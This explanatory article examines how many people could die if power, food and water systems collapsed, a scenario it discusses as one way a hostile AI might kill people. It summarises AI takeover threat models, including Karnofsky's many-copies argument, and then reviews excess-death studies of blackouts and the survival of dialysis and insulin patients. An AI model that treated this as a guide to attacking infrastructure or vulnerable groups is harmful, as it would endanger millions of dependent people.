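# Mass death from deliberately collapsed power, food and water systems

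## The claim and the systems it concerns

Infrastructure collapse is the loss of electricity, and of the water, fuel, transport and food supplies that depend on it, across at least one whole country for weeks or longer. Several writers on the dangers of artificial intelligence (AI) count it among the ways a hostile AI, meaning one that acts to kill or disable people for whatever reason, could kill huge numbers of people. They argue that most people in industrial countries cannot draw their own water, grow their own food or make their own medicine, so a hostile AI might not need a new germ or missile to kill many of them. It would have to stop the supplies and prevent their return.

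*An Overview of Catastrophic AI Risks* (Hendrycks, Mazeika and Woodside, 2023) says in a passage on cyberwarfare that cyberattacks could destroy electric grids and water supply systems, and that attacks strengthened by AI could be deadly for "the billions of people who rely on critical infrastructure for survival". Its example is a 2015 attack by the Russian military that left more than 200,000 Ukrainians without power for several hours. That outage was far smaller than a collapse that would threaten billions of lives, and the passage doesn't estimate how many people would die or from what causes.

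Others have asked how a computer program could do physical harm. Holden Karnofsky addressed that objection in *AI Could Defeat All Of Us Combined*, a post on his blog Cold Takes. He assumed that around 2036 a developer builds an AI able to do anything a person can do remotely from a computer. From estimates of the computing power needed to train and run such a system, he reasoned that the computers used for training could then run several hundred million copies for about a year each. That many copies could earn money, recruit human allies and break into computer systems around the world. Karnofsky used "defeat" to mean that people could all be killed, enslaved or forcibly contained. Two of those outcomes leave people alive, so an argument that AIs would win does not by itself show that people would die.

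The subject reached a much larger public in September 2026, when Jacob Coxon, an engineer, resigned from the AI company Anthropic and warned that people building AI believe it could kill everyone by the end of the decade, as Klare recounted in *How AI Could Kill Us All* (2026). Journalists then tried to explain how. Axios' *Here's how AI could kill us all* listed a cyberattack that cripples humanity's infrastructure, but did not say what people would then die of. The Week's *AI* described terrorists or dictators using AI to shut down power grids and water supplies, which it said could halt the global economy. ABC News' *A look at AI doomsday scenarios* (2026) quoted Coxon conceding that specific scenarios are "very difficult to convey", and a cybersecurity researcher, Juan Andrés Guerrero-Saade, dismissing the worst-case arguments as science fiction.

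In *How would AI actually kill all humans?* (Information Age, 2026), the computer scientist Toby Walsh made a more specific objection to one such story, in which an AI turns the planet into paperclip factories. He argued that the story confuses intelligence with power, because courts, planning rules and protesters would all get in the way. This is a fair objection to a plan that requires building things, but it is weaker against infrastructure collapse, because stopping a service doesn't require planning permission.

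ALLFED, a non-profit that studies how to feed people after global disasters, has at least identified one way that infrastructure collapse could kill people, which is through lost food production. It treats worldwide infrastructure loss as a category of catastrophe and lists cyberattacks, made more dangerous by AI, among the causes. ALLFED's *How catastrophes impact access to food* estimates that staple food production could fall by up to 48 per cent if industrial output ceased entirely. This does not translate directly into a number of deaths because, as ALLFED points out, famines often occur where food exists but hungry people cannot get it. ALLFED also says cyberattacks so far have been small compared with the disasters it studies.

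### Millions, most people, or everyone

Writers on the subject often run together three claims that need very different evidence.

The least demanding version of the claim is that millions would die. The world has more than eight billion people, so eight million deaths would be about one person in a thousand. A collapse confined to one or two populous countries could in principle kill that many people.

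If most people died, there would be more than four billion deaths. For that to happen, the collapse would have to cover most of the world and last until stocks ran out, and farming would have to fail as well as delivery. Even if the often-repeated figure that 90 per cent of Americans would die in a year without electricity were right, it would not show what would happen in other countries.

To kill everyone, a collapse of power, food and water systems would have to kill people who barely use them, such as subsistence farmers, who grow food mainly for their own households. Collapse kills people by cutting them off from systems they depend on, so it is least deadly to people like these. In *Could AI Really Kill Off Humans?*, Vermeer distinguished extinction from global catastrophe and societal collapse, and argued that extinction would be much harder to bring about than many people believe.

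The terms used in the debate blur these distinctions. *A Taxonomy of Omnicidal Futures Involving Artificial Intelligence* (Critch and Tsimerman, 2025) defines an omnicidal event as one that kills "all or almost all humans", which includes both extinction and a world with scattered survivors. "Doom" is even looser. Axios noted that some people use it to mean literal extinction, while others use it to mean the collapse of civilisation or the loss of human control.

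AI Impacts, a research group, has argued further that killing all humans would be suicide for an AI that is not self-sufficient, because AI systems run on electricity from a grid that people operate and on chips that people replace every few years. An AI that brought down the grid could lose its own power well before the last human died. This is a good reason to doubt that a self-preserving AI would choose the method soon. It does not apply to an AI that is indifferent to its own survival or has a separate power supply, and it does not change how many people would die if the collapse happened.

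### One city without electricity

A detailed official account of the dependence comes from Germany, where the research committee of the national parliament, the Bundestag, asked the parliament's technology assessment office what a long, widespread blackout would do. Petermann, Bradke and colleagues (2010) responded in *Hazards and vulnerability in modern societies* with a scenario in which several German states lose power for at least two weeks. The Bundestag published the full study as *Gefährdung und Verletzbarkeit moderner Gesellschaften* (2011). In the preface, the committee wrote that, as far as it could see, neither the literature nor official documents had yet analysed such an event systematically. As part of the groundwork, the consultancy EBP analysed several sectors for the office, and its *Consequences of a power outage on critical infrastructures* describes a longer disruption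 of about six weeks.

In a city inside the affected area, electric trains stop at once, trapping passengers, and traffic jams the junctions. Landlines stop working. Mobile networks overload within minutes or fail when their brief backup power runs out, and within days the public has no telephone or internet. Battery radios still work, and some broadcasters can keep transmitting.

Water fails next, because electric pumps draw it, move it through treatment and deliver it to households. Much of the storage and emergency power at German waterworks covers interruptions of less than a few hours. After that only gravity moves the water, so low-lying districts get less, higher ones get none, and toilets clog. Sewage plants usually have generators, but when those stop, the plants have to release untreated sewage into rivers and lakes. Petermann and colleagues expected the dangers of disease and fire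 to grow each day. The fire danger would grow because people without electricity would cook and light their rooms by other means while firefighters ran short of water.

Most filling stations close, and private traffic falls rapidly after the first 24 hours. Germany still has fuel at this point because the law requires large oil reserves, and gravity alone can fill a tanker lorry from a tank above ground. But the researchers doubted whether officials without working telephones could send enough lorries to the right places in time. Banks can keep settling payments with one another on emergency power, but cash machines and card terminals stop working, and many of the branches that stay open at first close after several days.

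A power cut spoils food in homes and disrupts the supply of more. A refrigerator keeps food safe for about four hours and a full freezer for about 48 (24 if half full), according to British official advice quoted in The Week's *How to survive a blackout*. Commercial warehouses hold very large stocks, but most of the food is frozen, and very few warehouses can power their cold rooms for more than two days. Most food factories stop immediately, and shoppers empty the shelves within a few days. On farms, generator fuel usually runs out after 24 hours, and pigs and chickens housed by the thousand may die within hours once ventilation and water fail.

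Hospitals have generators and are for a while the best-supplied places in the city, so people go to them. Most surgeries and pharmacies shut, and within a day some dialysis centres and nursing homes have to move their patients out. Insulin, stored blood and dialysis fluids run short during the first week. The researchers expected many people to suffer harm to their health or die by the end of that week at the latest, and they judged that medical care could not continue without supplies and staff from outside. Their summary gives no number of deaths.

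In a cascading failure, one system stops because another it depends on has stopped. The dependencies can also be circular. A hospital generator needs diesel, delivering the diesel requires a driver, and the driver needs a clear road and instructions.

The order of events is more reliable than the estimated timings, because the researchers worked from what backup equipment existed and how long it was built to last, and nobody had observed a modern German city going two weeks without power. They acknowledged many uncertainties about communications and thought popular assumptions about panic and apathy were largely questionable. Their conclusion that a collapse of all society would be almost impossible to prevent is stronger than their findings support, because they also found that much would keep working. Wolfram Geier and Peter Lauwe, writing in the German political journal APuZ (2024), judged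 a long and widespread blackout unlikely despite the growing risks from cyberattack and war, and considered civil protection well organised.

### Counting the dead

A doctor could seldom tell from a body that a collapse of this kind had caused the death. Researchers therefore count excess deaths, which are deaths above the number expected for that place and season without the event.

Suppose a city of one million has a two-week blackout at a time of year when about 25 people die there on an ordinary day. Without the blackout, about 350 deaths would be expected over the two weeks. If 500 people die, the excess is 150. The official count of deaths "caused by" the blackout might be 15.

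Both numbers can be reported in good faith, because an official count usually includes a death only when somebody connects it with the event. That is easy for carbon monoxide poisoning from a generator or a crash at a dark junction. But if an 80-year-old woman's heart fails on the fourth day in an unheated flat, her death is recorded as a heart death. So is the death of a man who missed dialysis, unless the doctor who signs the certificate knows he missed it and writes it down. Deaths that happen weeks later or in another town are even easier to miss, and a power cut can also disrupt the offices that register deaths.

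Excess deaths are an imperfect measure too. The expected number is an estimate, and actual deaths vary by chance. If 350 deaths are expected, the total will often be 20 or so higher or lower by chance, so a blackout that killed ten people would not be detectable. If many residents flee, deaths in the city fall for that reason alone. If some of the dead would have died within weeks anyway, deaths dip after the peak, and a count that ends before the dip overstates the lasting loss. The method also subtracts lives saved, for instance by lighter traffic. For a large event, these errors matter less than those of the official count, which tends to miss most indirect deaths.

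### Duration, extent, stocks and season

Four conditions do most to determine how many people a given failure kills.

The first is how long it lasts. Harm builds up unevenly because batteries, tanks and medicine supplies run out at different times. A city that looks fairly orderly on the second day can be in serious trouble on the eighth.

How far the failure spreads determines whether places that still work can provide repair crews, food, fuel, medicine and refuge. Nearly every remedy in the German study depends on such places. Traders bring in food from other regions, the army sends staff and tents, and European partners can assist under standing agreements. This help is available when several German states lose power, but most of it would not be if a blackout of the same length covered all of Europe.

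Stocks are food, fuel, medicine and fertilizer already made and stored when supply stops. The number of days a stock lasts equals the amount stored divided by the gap between daily use and daily resupply. A hospital with enough fuel to run its generators for three days at normal use can run them for four and a half days if deliveries cover a third of that use, and for 18 days if it also halves its use. Partial resupply and reduced use can therefore make a stock last much longer, provided that it can reach the people who need it.

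The season determines what people need most urgently. A failure in winter cuts off heating, and one in summer cuts off cooling. Farms lose far more food from a month without fuel at planting or harvest than from a month without it in between.

These conditions also make the historical record hard to interpret. *What happens during a blackout* (Petermann, Bradke and colleagues, 2011) found that recent outages in Europe and North America had been local and had lasted a week at most. In 2005, heavy snow cut off power to some 250,000 people in Germany's Münsterland region, in some cases for up to five days. A deliberate attack in Berlin in January 2026 left tens of thousands of households without electricity and heating (Euro Security, *Known risks, familiar words, familiar failures*, 2026), while the rest of the city and country still had both. Some failures have lasted longer, notably in Puerto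 Rico, where parts of the island waited months for power after Hurricane Maria in 2017, but ships still brought food and fuel, and crews came from the mainland.

Every observed case has been local or temporary, and usually both, so any death toll for a whole country or the world is an extrapolation. Multiplying a short outage's daily deaths by more days and more people is a poor way to estimate that toll. The frailest people tend to die early, which would lower the later death rate, but stocks run out late, which would raise it. Nobody has observed which effect is larger over several months in a modern country that outside help can't reach.

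## Death records from peacetime blackouts

Researchers have estimated excess deaths for several blackouts in rich places. The three most informative are the 2025 blackout in Spain and Portugal, which lasted about ten hours, the 2003 blackout in New York, which lasted about a day, and the blackout in Puerto Rico after Hurricane Maria in 2017, which lasted months. Outside help was available in all three, so they are a better guide to the early part of a collapse than to its later stages.

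### Spain and Portugal, April 2025

Electricity failed across mainland Spain and Portugal at 12:33 on 28 April 2025 and was back almost everywhere by the next morning. Officials reported eight deaths, seven in Spain and one in Portugal. Four of the deaths resulted from makeshift substitutes for mains power, which can cause fires or carbon monoxide poisoning.

Konstantinoudis and Riou (2026), in *Excess mortality attributable to the 2025 Iberian Peninsula blackout*, looked for deaths that nobody had connected with the blackout by comparing actual deaths in 22 regions with the number expected on those dates. They modelled the expected number from daily death records going back to 2010, leaving out the worst weeks of COVID-19 and allowing for temperature, season, day of the week and public holidays. They tried three versions of the model and kept the one that best predicted deaths in the weeks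 before the blackout.

The study found nothing unusual on the day of the blackout. Over three days, Spain had an estimated 167 more deaths than expected, and under the model there is a 95 per cent chance that the true excess was between 28 and 300. Women aged 85 and over accounted for an estimated 98 of the 167. Over the whole week the estimate dropped to 72, with a 95 per cent interval from 202 fewer deaths than expected to 319 more, so the study could not detect any lasting effect. Portugal showed no clear effect over any period.

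Spain's own surveillance team had already estimated the excess over the same three days in *Exploring all-cause mortality surveillance during the Iberian Peninsula power outage* (García-García, León-Gómez and colleagues, 2025). The team expected 3,483 deaths and counted 3,630, an excess of 147 with an interval from −35 to 330. It then made the same calculation for 162 spring days across six years, and the blackout ranked twelfth. An excess of that size therefore occurs on about one spring day in fifteen, usually without a blackout, and the team did not attribute it to the blackout.

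Both teams worked largely from the same death records, so the similarity of their estimates, 147 and 167, is weaker confirmation than agreement between independent studies would be. They also disagree about which age group had the largest excess; García-García and colleagues found it was people aged 65 to 84, not those over 85. Konstantinoudis and Riou report a 2.4 per cent rise for Spain, which is hard to reconcile with the surveillance figures, since 167 is nearly 5 per cent of 3,483. The blackout probably killed more people in Spain than the seven in the official count, but the true number could be a few dozen or a few hundred.

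The drop from 167 to 72 implies that Spain had roughly 95 fewer deaths than expected from the fourth day through the seventh. This could be mortality displacement, meaning that some of the dead would have died within days anyway. It could also be chance, since four more days of ordinary variation can easily hide an effect this small, and the Spanish figures aren't enough to tell which.

### New York, August 2003, and smaller outages

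New York lost power at about 4:10 pm on 14 August 2003, with temperatures above 32°C, and parts of the city had no power until the following evening. Anderson and Bell, in *Lights Out*, modelled daily deaths in the city from 1987 to 2005 and measured how far deaths on the blackout days departed from the usual pattern. Accidental deaths rose by 122 per cent (interval 28 to 287) and all other deaths by 25 per cent (12 to 41), for a total of about 90 excess deaths.

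They give that split only in percentages, but most of the 90 extra deaths must have been from illness. Accidents could make up most of them only if they caused more than a sixth of the city's deaths on a normal day, and they cause far fewer. The NYC Health Department's *How power outages affect health* suggests several reasons for the deaths from illness, including medical equipment that people could not charge, the loss of air conditioning, and the strain of living without lifts. Pumped drinking water also failed in buildings of more than six floors, according to *Power Outage Preparedness and Concern among Vulnerable New York City Residents*.

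Displacement does not explain the New York deaths. If it did, deaths should have dipped afterwards, but Anderson and Bell found that they stayed slightly above normal for the rest of August. The percentage increase was also several times larger than in Spain. Konstantinoudis and Riou think the mild April weather may be one reason Spain's increase was smaller.

Smaller outages have had smaller effects, or none that researchers could find. Deaths rose by 2 to 6 per cent in the one to three days after local power cuts in New York between 2002 and 2014. *Heat-related mortality and ambulance transport after a power outage* (Yamasaki and colleagues, 2024) concluded that power cuts around Tokyo after a 2019 typhoon had little effect on mortality. A much larger American study, *The association between power outages and cardiovascular and respiratory hospitalizations*, covered hospital admissions,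 not deaths, and followed more than 23 million people aged 65 and over through 2018. After outages of eight hours or more, emergency admissions rose by about 4 per cent for heart disease and 5 per cent for lung disease.

### Puerto Rico after Hurricane Maria

Hurricane Maria struck Puerto Rico, a US territory with about 3.3 million people, on 20 September 2017. *Mortality in Puerto Rico after Hurricane Maria* (Kishore, Marqués and colleagues, 2018) found that by the end of the year the average household had gone 84 days without electricity, 68 without water and 41 without mobile phone coverage. The blackout is the longest well-studied one in a rich jurisdiction. In early December the official death count was 64.

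That number was low mainly because of the rules for counting. George Washington University's *Ascertainment of the Estimated Excess Mortality from Hurricane María in Puerto Rico*, an independent assessment commissioned by the governor, found that officials counted only deaths caused directly by the storm, such as those from collapsing buildings, flying debris and drowning. A forensic institute had to confirm each one, so either the body had to go to San Juan, the capital, or an examiner had to travel to the body. Most doctors had no formal training in filling in death certificates, and some told interviewers that they hesitated to link a death to the hurricane for fear of liability.

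Kishore and colleagues estimated deaths from a household survey instead of death certificates. Early in 2018, their interviewers visited 3,299 randomly chosen households, home to 9,522 people, and recorded 38 deaths between the hurricane and the end of December. That is a yearly rate of 14.3 deaths per 1,000 people, 62 per cent higher than in the same months of 2016, and equivalent to 4,645 excess deaths across the island. The confidence interval is wide, from 793 to 8,498, because each death in the sample represented about 350 on the island. The survey also missed the deaths of people who had lived alone, because no one was left in the household to report them. Correcting for this raised the estimate to 5,740.

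The George Washington University team counted every registered death instead of taking a sample. The registry recorded 16,608 deaths from September 2017 to February 2018, which was 2,975 more (interval 2,658 to 3,290) than the 13,633 expected from earlier years. This period is two months longer than the survey's. Up to the end of December, the registry-based excess was 2,098, less than half the survey's estimate of 4,645.

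The survey's central figure appears too high. Its death rate, applied to 3.4 million people, implies about 13,600 deaths in the 102 days from the hurricane to the end of December. The registry recorded only 11,375 from the start of September to the end of December, a period of 122 days. Unless thousands of deaths went unregistered, the survey, by chance, sampled too many households with a death. The registry-based estimate falls well within the survey's interval, so the two estimates are compatible.

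The estimate of 2,975 deaths depends heavily on an adjustment for emigration. Puerto Rico lost about 8 per cent of its population between September and February, so simply comparing deaths with the year before understates the toll. *Excess mortality and associated community risk factors related to hurricane Maria* (Cowan, Zavala and colleagues, 2025) made that simple comparison for mid-September to the end of March and found only 1,650 more deaths. But the adjustment can also overstate the toll, because many of those who left were young and unlikely to die wherever they lived. In the household survey, people who left and did not return, or were missing, had a median age of 25, compared with 50 for those who stayed or died. The university's model allowed for age only in three broad bands. Cowan and colleagues cite a review that puts the toll at 3,000 to 3,500 after accounting for displacement,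 and about 3,000 seems the most reasonable single figure.

It is harder to say how many of those people died for lack of electricity or medical care. Relatives told Kishore and colleagues that delayed or blocked care had caused about a third of the deaths, and the storm itself nearly a tenth. That third is only about a dozen of the 38 deaths, and nobody could check the relatives' accounts. Still, 31 per cent of all households reported some disruption to medical services, most often because they couldn't get medicine.

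In *A Closer Look at Indirect Causes of Death After Hurricane Maria*, Lugo and Rivera (2023) found excess deaths from heart disease, diabetes, Alzheimer's and Parkinson's diseases, kidney failure, pneumonia and influenza, and sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. They found no significant excess from cancer or traffic accidents. The cancer result is evidence against a mistake in the population estimate, which would have made deaths from every cause appear to rise. Lugo and Rivera suggest that missed treatment explains many of the diabetes and kidney deaths, and that shortages of clean water contributed to the sepsis, since 20 of Puerto Rico's 51 wastewater plants were still out of service a month after the storm. These explanations are plausible, but a death certificate does not record whether the person had electricity. The George Washington researchers also wanted more research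 into how the hurricane was involved in the 2,975 deaths, according to GW Today's *Poor, Elderly Puerto Ricans Faced Risk of Dying*.

Kishore and colleagues found no clear link between a district's remoteness and its death rate, even though remote districts waited longest for electricity. With only 38 deaths to analyse, they could easily have missed a link. Florida provides a better test, because Hurricane Irma cut power to some nursing homes and not to others. Skarha and colleagues (2021), in *Association of Power Outage With Mortality and Hospitalizations*, found that residents of homes that lost power had about 25 per cent higher odds of dying within a week of landfall, and about 10 per cent higher odds within a month. Those homes may also have suffered more storm damage, but this comparison comes closer than the Puerto Rican studies to isolating the effect of the outage.

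### Cuba since 2024

Cuba should be the most relevant case, because blackouts have repeatedly covered the whole country since October 2024. Chronicle.lu's *Cuba's Electrical Grid Collapses Again, Plunging Island Into Darkness* (2026) reported another complete grid collapse on 18 September 2026. CBS News' *Cuba's power grid collapses again, leaving millions without electricity* (2026) counted at least six collapses that year, while Morales (2026), in *Cuba's Power Grid Faces Slow Recovery After Eighth Nationwide Blackout in 2026*, counted eight. On 25 October, two eastern provinces lost their connection to the grid, according to The Rio Times' *Cuba Grid Fails Again in 2 Eastern Provinces* (2026).

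None of these reports gives a death toll, so researchers cannot yet use Cuba to estimate how many people a failing national grid kills. Good death records alone would not be enough, because many Cubans have emigrated in recent years, which raises the same problem as in Puerto Rico, and shortages of food and medicine would make it hard to isolate the effect of the blackouts.

### From ten hours to a year

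The Spanish estimate is equivalent to about 9 extra deaths per million people for each day without power. The Spanish regions that Konstantinoudis and Riou studied have about 45 million people, so 167 deaths is 3.7 per million, and the blackout lasted ten hours, which is 0.42 of a day. Similar calculations for New York and Puerto Rico give similar rates. Multiplying these rates to estimate deaths in other blackouts may be misleading.

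| Outage | Excess deaths | People affected (millions) | Days without power | Excess deaths per million per day without power |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Spain, 2025 | 167 | 45 | 0.42 | 9 |
| New York, 2003 | 90 | 8 | up to 1.2 | 9 or more |
| Puerto Rico, to December 2017 | 2,098 | 3.3 | 84 (average) | 7.5 |

Some of this agreement is luck. The interval for Spain runs from 1.5 to 16, Puerto Rico's figure would be about 16 if it were based on the household survey, and the Puerto Rican deaths include those caused by the storm.

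Over 365 days, the Spanish rate comes to about 3,200 deaths per million people, or 0.3 per cent of the population. The normal death rate in a country like Spain is around 0.9 per cent a year, so deaths would rise by about a third. That would mean more than 300,000 extra deaths in a country of 100 million people, and roughly 26 million worldwide. A linear extrapolation from the Spanish blackout therefore gives a global death toll in the millions, but far below most of the population.

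The line is probably too steep. If the blackout mostly brought the Spanish deaths forward by a few days, many of them would not add to a yearly total, and starting from the one-week estimate of 72 gives 0.14 per cent instead of 0.3. Some dangers, such as dark junctions and people stuck in lifts, come with the sudden failure and do not recur every day. People also adapt by sharing generators, moving in with relatives or leaving. The George Washington University figures for Puerto Rico show excess deaths declining over time. If nearly all the excess in September and October came after the hurricane, there were about 30 extra deaths a day until the end of October and about 14 a day from November to February. Crews were restoring power during those months, so adaptation explains only part of the decline.

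The line could also be far too shallow. A ten-hour blackout ends before most stocks run out, so the Spanish rate includes almost no deaths from hunger or from epidemics caused by untreated water. A year of collapse across a whole continent would also lack the outside help that reached Puerto Rico. The often-repeated figure of 90 per cent dead within a year would require a death toll nearly 300 times what the Spanish rate implies, with almost all of the deaths coming from causes that barely appear in these records.

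## Clinical records of patients who depend on power and supplies

In Spain, New York and Puerto Rico, power returned or outside help arrived before most patients ran out of treatment. Clinical records help show what would happen if neither came. Doctors have measured how long people live after some treatments stop, and recent wars have interrupted treatment for thousands of people at once.

### How long people live without dialysis

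Healthy kidneys remove waste, excess water and potassium from the blood. When they fail, a machine can filter the blood instead (haemodialysis), ideally in three sessions a week of about four hours each. Some patients use peritoneal dialysis, which runs fluid into and out of the abdomen, usually at home. Without dialysis, potassium can build up until it stops the heart, or fluid can fill the lungs.

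So and Li (2024), in *Prognostication After Dialysis Withdrawal*, examined the records of 239 Australian patients who died after stopping dialysis. Patients on haemodialysis survived a median of six days after their last session, and those on peritoneal dialysis survived a median of four. In each group, 13 per cent were still alive after two weeks. *Position statement of the Brazilian Society of Nephrology* cites a much larger study in which median survival was seven days and 4.4 per cent of patients died more than 30 days after stopping. *A review of supportive care for older people* cites a study in which the longest survival was 48 days.

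Most of these patients stopped dialysis because they were already very ill, so an ordinary patient whose clinic closes would probably live longer than these figures suggest. In So and Li's study, people who stopped for psychosocial reasons lived longer, with a median survival of 8.5 days after stopping haemodialysis and 10.5 days after stopping peritoneal dialysis. Haemodialysis patients who still produced urine also lived longer.

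About four million people worldwide are on dialysis, but they are spread very unevenly. The United States has roughly 550,000 dialysis patients, or about 1,600 per million people, about three times the world average. In many poor countries, people with kidney failure die without starting treatment, so a collapse would cut off far fewer patients from dialysis there.

### Dialysis during storms and wars

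A haemodialysis session uses more than 100 litres of purified water. It also requires electricity, filters, chemicals, trained staff and a way for the patient to get to the clinic. Losing any one of these can stop treatment.

After Hurricane Katrina struck the American Gulf Coast in 2005, 94 dialysis centres closed for at least a week, according to *Conflict Nephrology*. In New Orleans, 44 per cent of patients missed at least one session, and almost 17 per cent missed three or more. Patients who missed three or more had about twice the odds of hospitalisation. *Natural Disasters in the Americas, Dialysis Patients, and Implications for Emergency Planning* cites an estimate of 140 extra kidney-related admissions, equal to about 3 per cent of patients at the affected clinics. Many patients left and found treatment elsewhere in Louisiana or in Georgia or Texas.

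Deaths among dialysis patients rose little in two later storms. *Access to Care for VA Dialysis Patients During Superstorm Sandy* found that 1.83 per cent of dialysis patients around New York died in the month after the 2012 storm, compared with 1.6 per cent in the same month a year earlier. About 59 per cent of haemodialysis patients had an early session before the storm. After Hurricane Maria, *Changes in Migration and Mortality Among Patients With Kidney Failure* found no significant change in mortality among Puerto Rico's dialysis patients, many of whom moved to the mainland for treatment. Maria killed about 3,000 people in all, so this finding is good evidence that outside help can protect even very dependent patients from a long blackout.

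Patients in Gaza have had much less chance to leave. The territory had about 1,100 dialysis patients when the war began in October 2023. In *Dialysis patients struggle to get treatment in blockaded Gaza* (Shurafa and Magdy, 2025), the head of the kidney department at Shifa Hospital said that at least 417 patients had died for lack of proper treatment by April 2025, equal to 38 per cent of the original number. The Palestinian Centre for Human Rights (PCHR), in *Kidney Failure Patients Without Healthcare* (2025), put the toll at 472 of 1,200, or 39 per cent.

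Many dialysis patients die each year even with good care, so not all of these are excess deaths. If the normal death rate were 15 per cent a year, about 240 of the 1,100 would have died within 18 months anyway, leaving an excess of roughly 180. Counting living patients avoids deciding why each person died. Mamode, Fernandez-Diaz and colleagues (2026), in *Gaza*, report that 629 were alive and receiving dialysis by November 2024. But that count includes new patients and omits people who have left Gaza.

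Dialysis patients in Sudan appear to have died faster. The director of the state kidney centre, Nizar Zulfu, said that 3,800 of about 8,000 patients died in the first year of the war, from April 2023 to April 2024, according to Sudan Tribune's *Sudan dialysis deaths hit 50% in first year of war* (2025). He blamed medicine shortages, closed clinics and mass displacement. The article does not explain how the centre traced patients who had fled, so the centre could have counted some of them as dead. Zulfu also said that 5,720 patients remained in the country and 280 had gone abroad. That makes 6,000 patients, about 1,800 more than the roughly 4,200 who would have survived from the original group. New patients could account for the difference.

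Taha, Hussein and colleagues (2026), in *Hemodialysis under fire*, interviewed 133 displaced patients in Port Sudan. More than 85 per cent had missed at least one dialysis session during active fighting, and more than 70 per cent named transport as a major barrier. The survey could include only people who had survived and reached a working clinic. *The implications of the Sudan war on healthcare workers and facilities* reports that blackouts killed some patients in the city of El Obeid.

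The war in Ethiopia's Tigray region began in November 2020. *Vicarious trauma on the hemodialysis healthcare workers* reports that mortality among haemodialysis patients at the region's only dialysis hospital rose from 25.5 per cent before the war to 53.1 per cent afterwards. The comparison is rough, because the later patients may have been sicker. According to *Dialysis Service in the Embattled Tigray Region of Ethiopia*, most of the hospital's 81 dialysis patients in 2021 were new, and all the new ones had started dialysis as emergencies.

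Some dialysis continued in all three wars. In a survey cited by Mamode and colleagues, 42 per cent of Gaza's patients had survived with an average of nine days between sessions. Severe rationing can therefore kill 40 or 50 per cent of patients. If dialysis stopped completely and patients could not leave, nearly all those with permanent kidney failure would die, most within a month.

### Diabetes before insulin and after it

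People with type 1 diabetes make little or no insulin, the hormone that lets the body use sugar. Without injections, the body breaks down fat so fast that acids build up in the blood. This condition, called ketoacidosis, leads to coma and death.

Before insulin was available, most diabetic children died within months to a few years of diagnosis, according to *Why were "starvation diets" promoted for diabetes in the pre-insulin period?* (Mazur, 2011). Mazur reanalysed the records of 76 patients whom a New York hospital had treated with severe fasting from 1914 onwards. By February 1918, 75 per cent of those admitted before the age of ten had died, as had 71 per cent of the teenagers but only 18 per cent of those aged 50 or over. Most of the older patients probably had type 2 diabetes, in which the body still makes some insulin. Elizabeth Hughes, who fell ill at 11, survived for about three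 years on such a diet. Her weight fell from 34 to 20 kilograms before insulin became available, and she lived to 73.

Today's patients would generally die sooner than those children, because newly diagnosed children often still make some insulin, while people who have had type 1 diabetes for years may make almost none. Ketoacidosis can begin within a day or two of their last dose and kill within days if untreated. Small rationed doses could keep some alive for weeks or months.

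Evidence from modern wars confirms the danger but gives no reliable death rate. *Continuity of Chronic Disease Care in Gaza* reports that 41 per cent of diabetic patients attending Gaza's primary health centres had missed insulin doses because stocks ran out, and 9 per cent had developed ketoacidosis. Those figures exclude anyone who died before reaching a centre. In Sudan, a charity that cared for about 11,000 diabetic children before the war has since lost patients to insulin shortages. In Direct Relief's *Against a background of war Sudan works to restore clinics distribute medicine* (2025), one of the charity's doctors described hearing every day of deaths from insulin shortages or complications.

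Roughly nine million people worldwide have type 1 diabetes, about two million of them in the United States. Several times as many people with type 2 diabetes use insulin. Losing insulin would harm people with type 2 diabetes and kill some of them, but many could live for years without it. Eating less would lower some people's blood sugar.

### Patients who depend on machines

A person who cannot breathe without a ventilator dies within minutes if it stops, unless someone pumps air into their lungs by hand. Some people who use oxygen at home would be in danger within hours of losing it, while others with chronic lung disease could survive for months or longer in worse health.

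Without an incubator, a parent can often keep a premature baby warm by holding the baby against bare skin, but the smallest babies may also need help with breathing and feeding, and could die within minutes or days without it. Adults in intensive care face a similar range of risks. A patient recovering from surgery may need little more than nursing, while another may depend on a ventilator, oxygen and a pump delivering drugs to maintain blood pressure.

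The best count of people using powered equipment at home comes from emPOWER, a US government programme that uses insurance claims to help emergency workers find them. It covers people on Medicare, the federal insurance scheme for those aged 65 and over and some younger disabled people. *HHS emPOWER Program* (Finne, 2025) reported that more than 4.5 million people relied on powered equipment, certain essential health services such as home oxygen, or both. ASTHO's *When the Power Fails* (2021) gave a figure of 2.7 million for powered equipment alone.

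Neither number is an estimate of how many people would die. HHS's *Medicare At-Risk Populations by Geography* lists ventilators and oxygen concentrators (machines that extract oxygen from the air), but also electric beds, wheelchairs and scooters. The count also leaves out people who have only private insurance.

### Batteries, generators and medicine stocks

Most home medical devices have batteries that last only three to eight hours, according to Dean and Asmussen's *Power Outages Can Threaten the Lives of Medical Device Users*. Their survey analysis found that about 60 per cent of American households with such devices were financially stable homeowners, the group most likely to have a generator. Another 7 per cent or so, mostly poor urban renters, had almost no backup. Rescuers may not know where device users live. In a 2013 trial in New Orleans described by Finne, claims data identified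 611 people with a ventilator or oxygen concentrator, but the city's register of people with special needs listed only 15 of them.

American hospitals generally plan for 96 hours without outside support, though some may not store enough fuel to last that long. A generator usually powers only part of the building, so staff must choose which services to keep. With regular diesel deliveries, it can run for weeks before it needs maintenance or parts.

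Dialysis depends on other supplies as well as fuel. Middle East Eye reported that a fuel shortage had shut down dialysis at Shifa, which was treating about half of Gaza's 728 remaining kidney patients. A year later, according to PCHR (2026), a shortage of sodium bicarbonate, a cheap chemical used in dialysis fluid, put 25 of the hospital's 51 machines out of service. Staff also cut sessions from four hours to three. Global Issues' *Gaza* (2026) described worn-out machines and shortages of spare parts at another hospital. Even with enough fuel, a clinic would have to stop haemodialysis if it could not purify enough water.

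Medicines kept at home last longer than batteries. Someone who collects 90 days of insulin at a time has on average about 45 days left when supplies stop. Using less can make the insulin last longer, at some risk, and patients can share with those who have none. Heat gradually spoils insulin, so without refrigeration it does not last as long in summer.

### An upper bound for one country

Adding these groups gives a rough upper bound on how many people would die if no care returned. The sum for the United States, which has about 340 million people, is as follows.

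| Group | People (millions) | Share of population | Likely survival without care |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dialysis patients | 0.55 | 0.16% | Days to weeks |
| People with type 1 diabetes | 2 | 0.6% | Days to months |
| Other insulin users | 6 | 1.8% | Often months or years |
| Medicare patients in the emPOWER count | 4.5 | 1.3% | Minutes to years |
| Intensive care patients, including newborns, on one day | 0.1 | 0.03% | Minutes to days for the sickest |
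| Total | 13 | 3.9% | |

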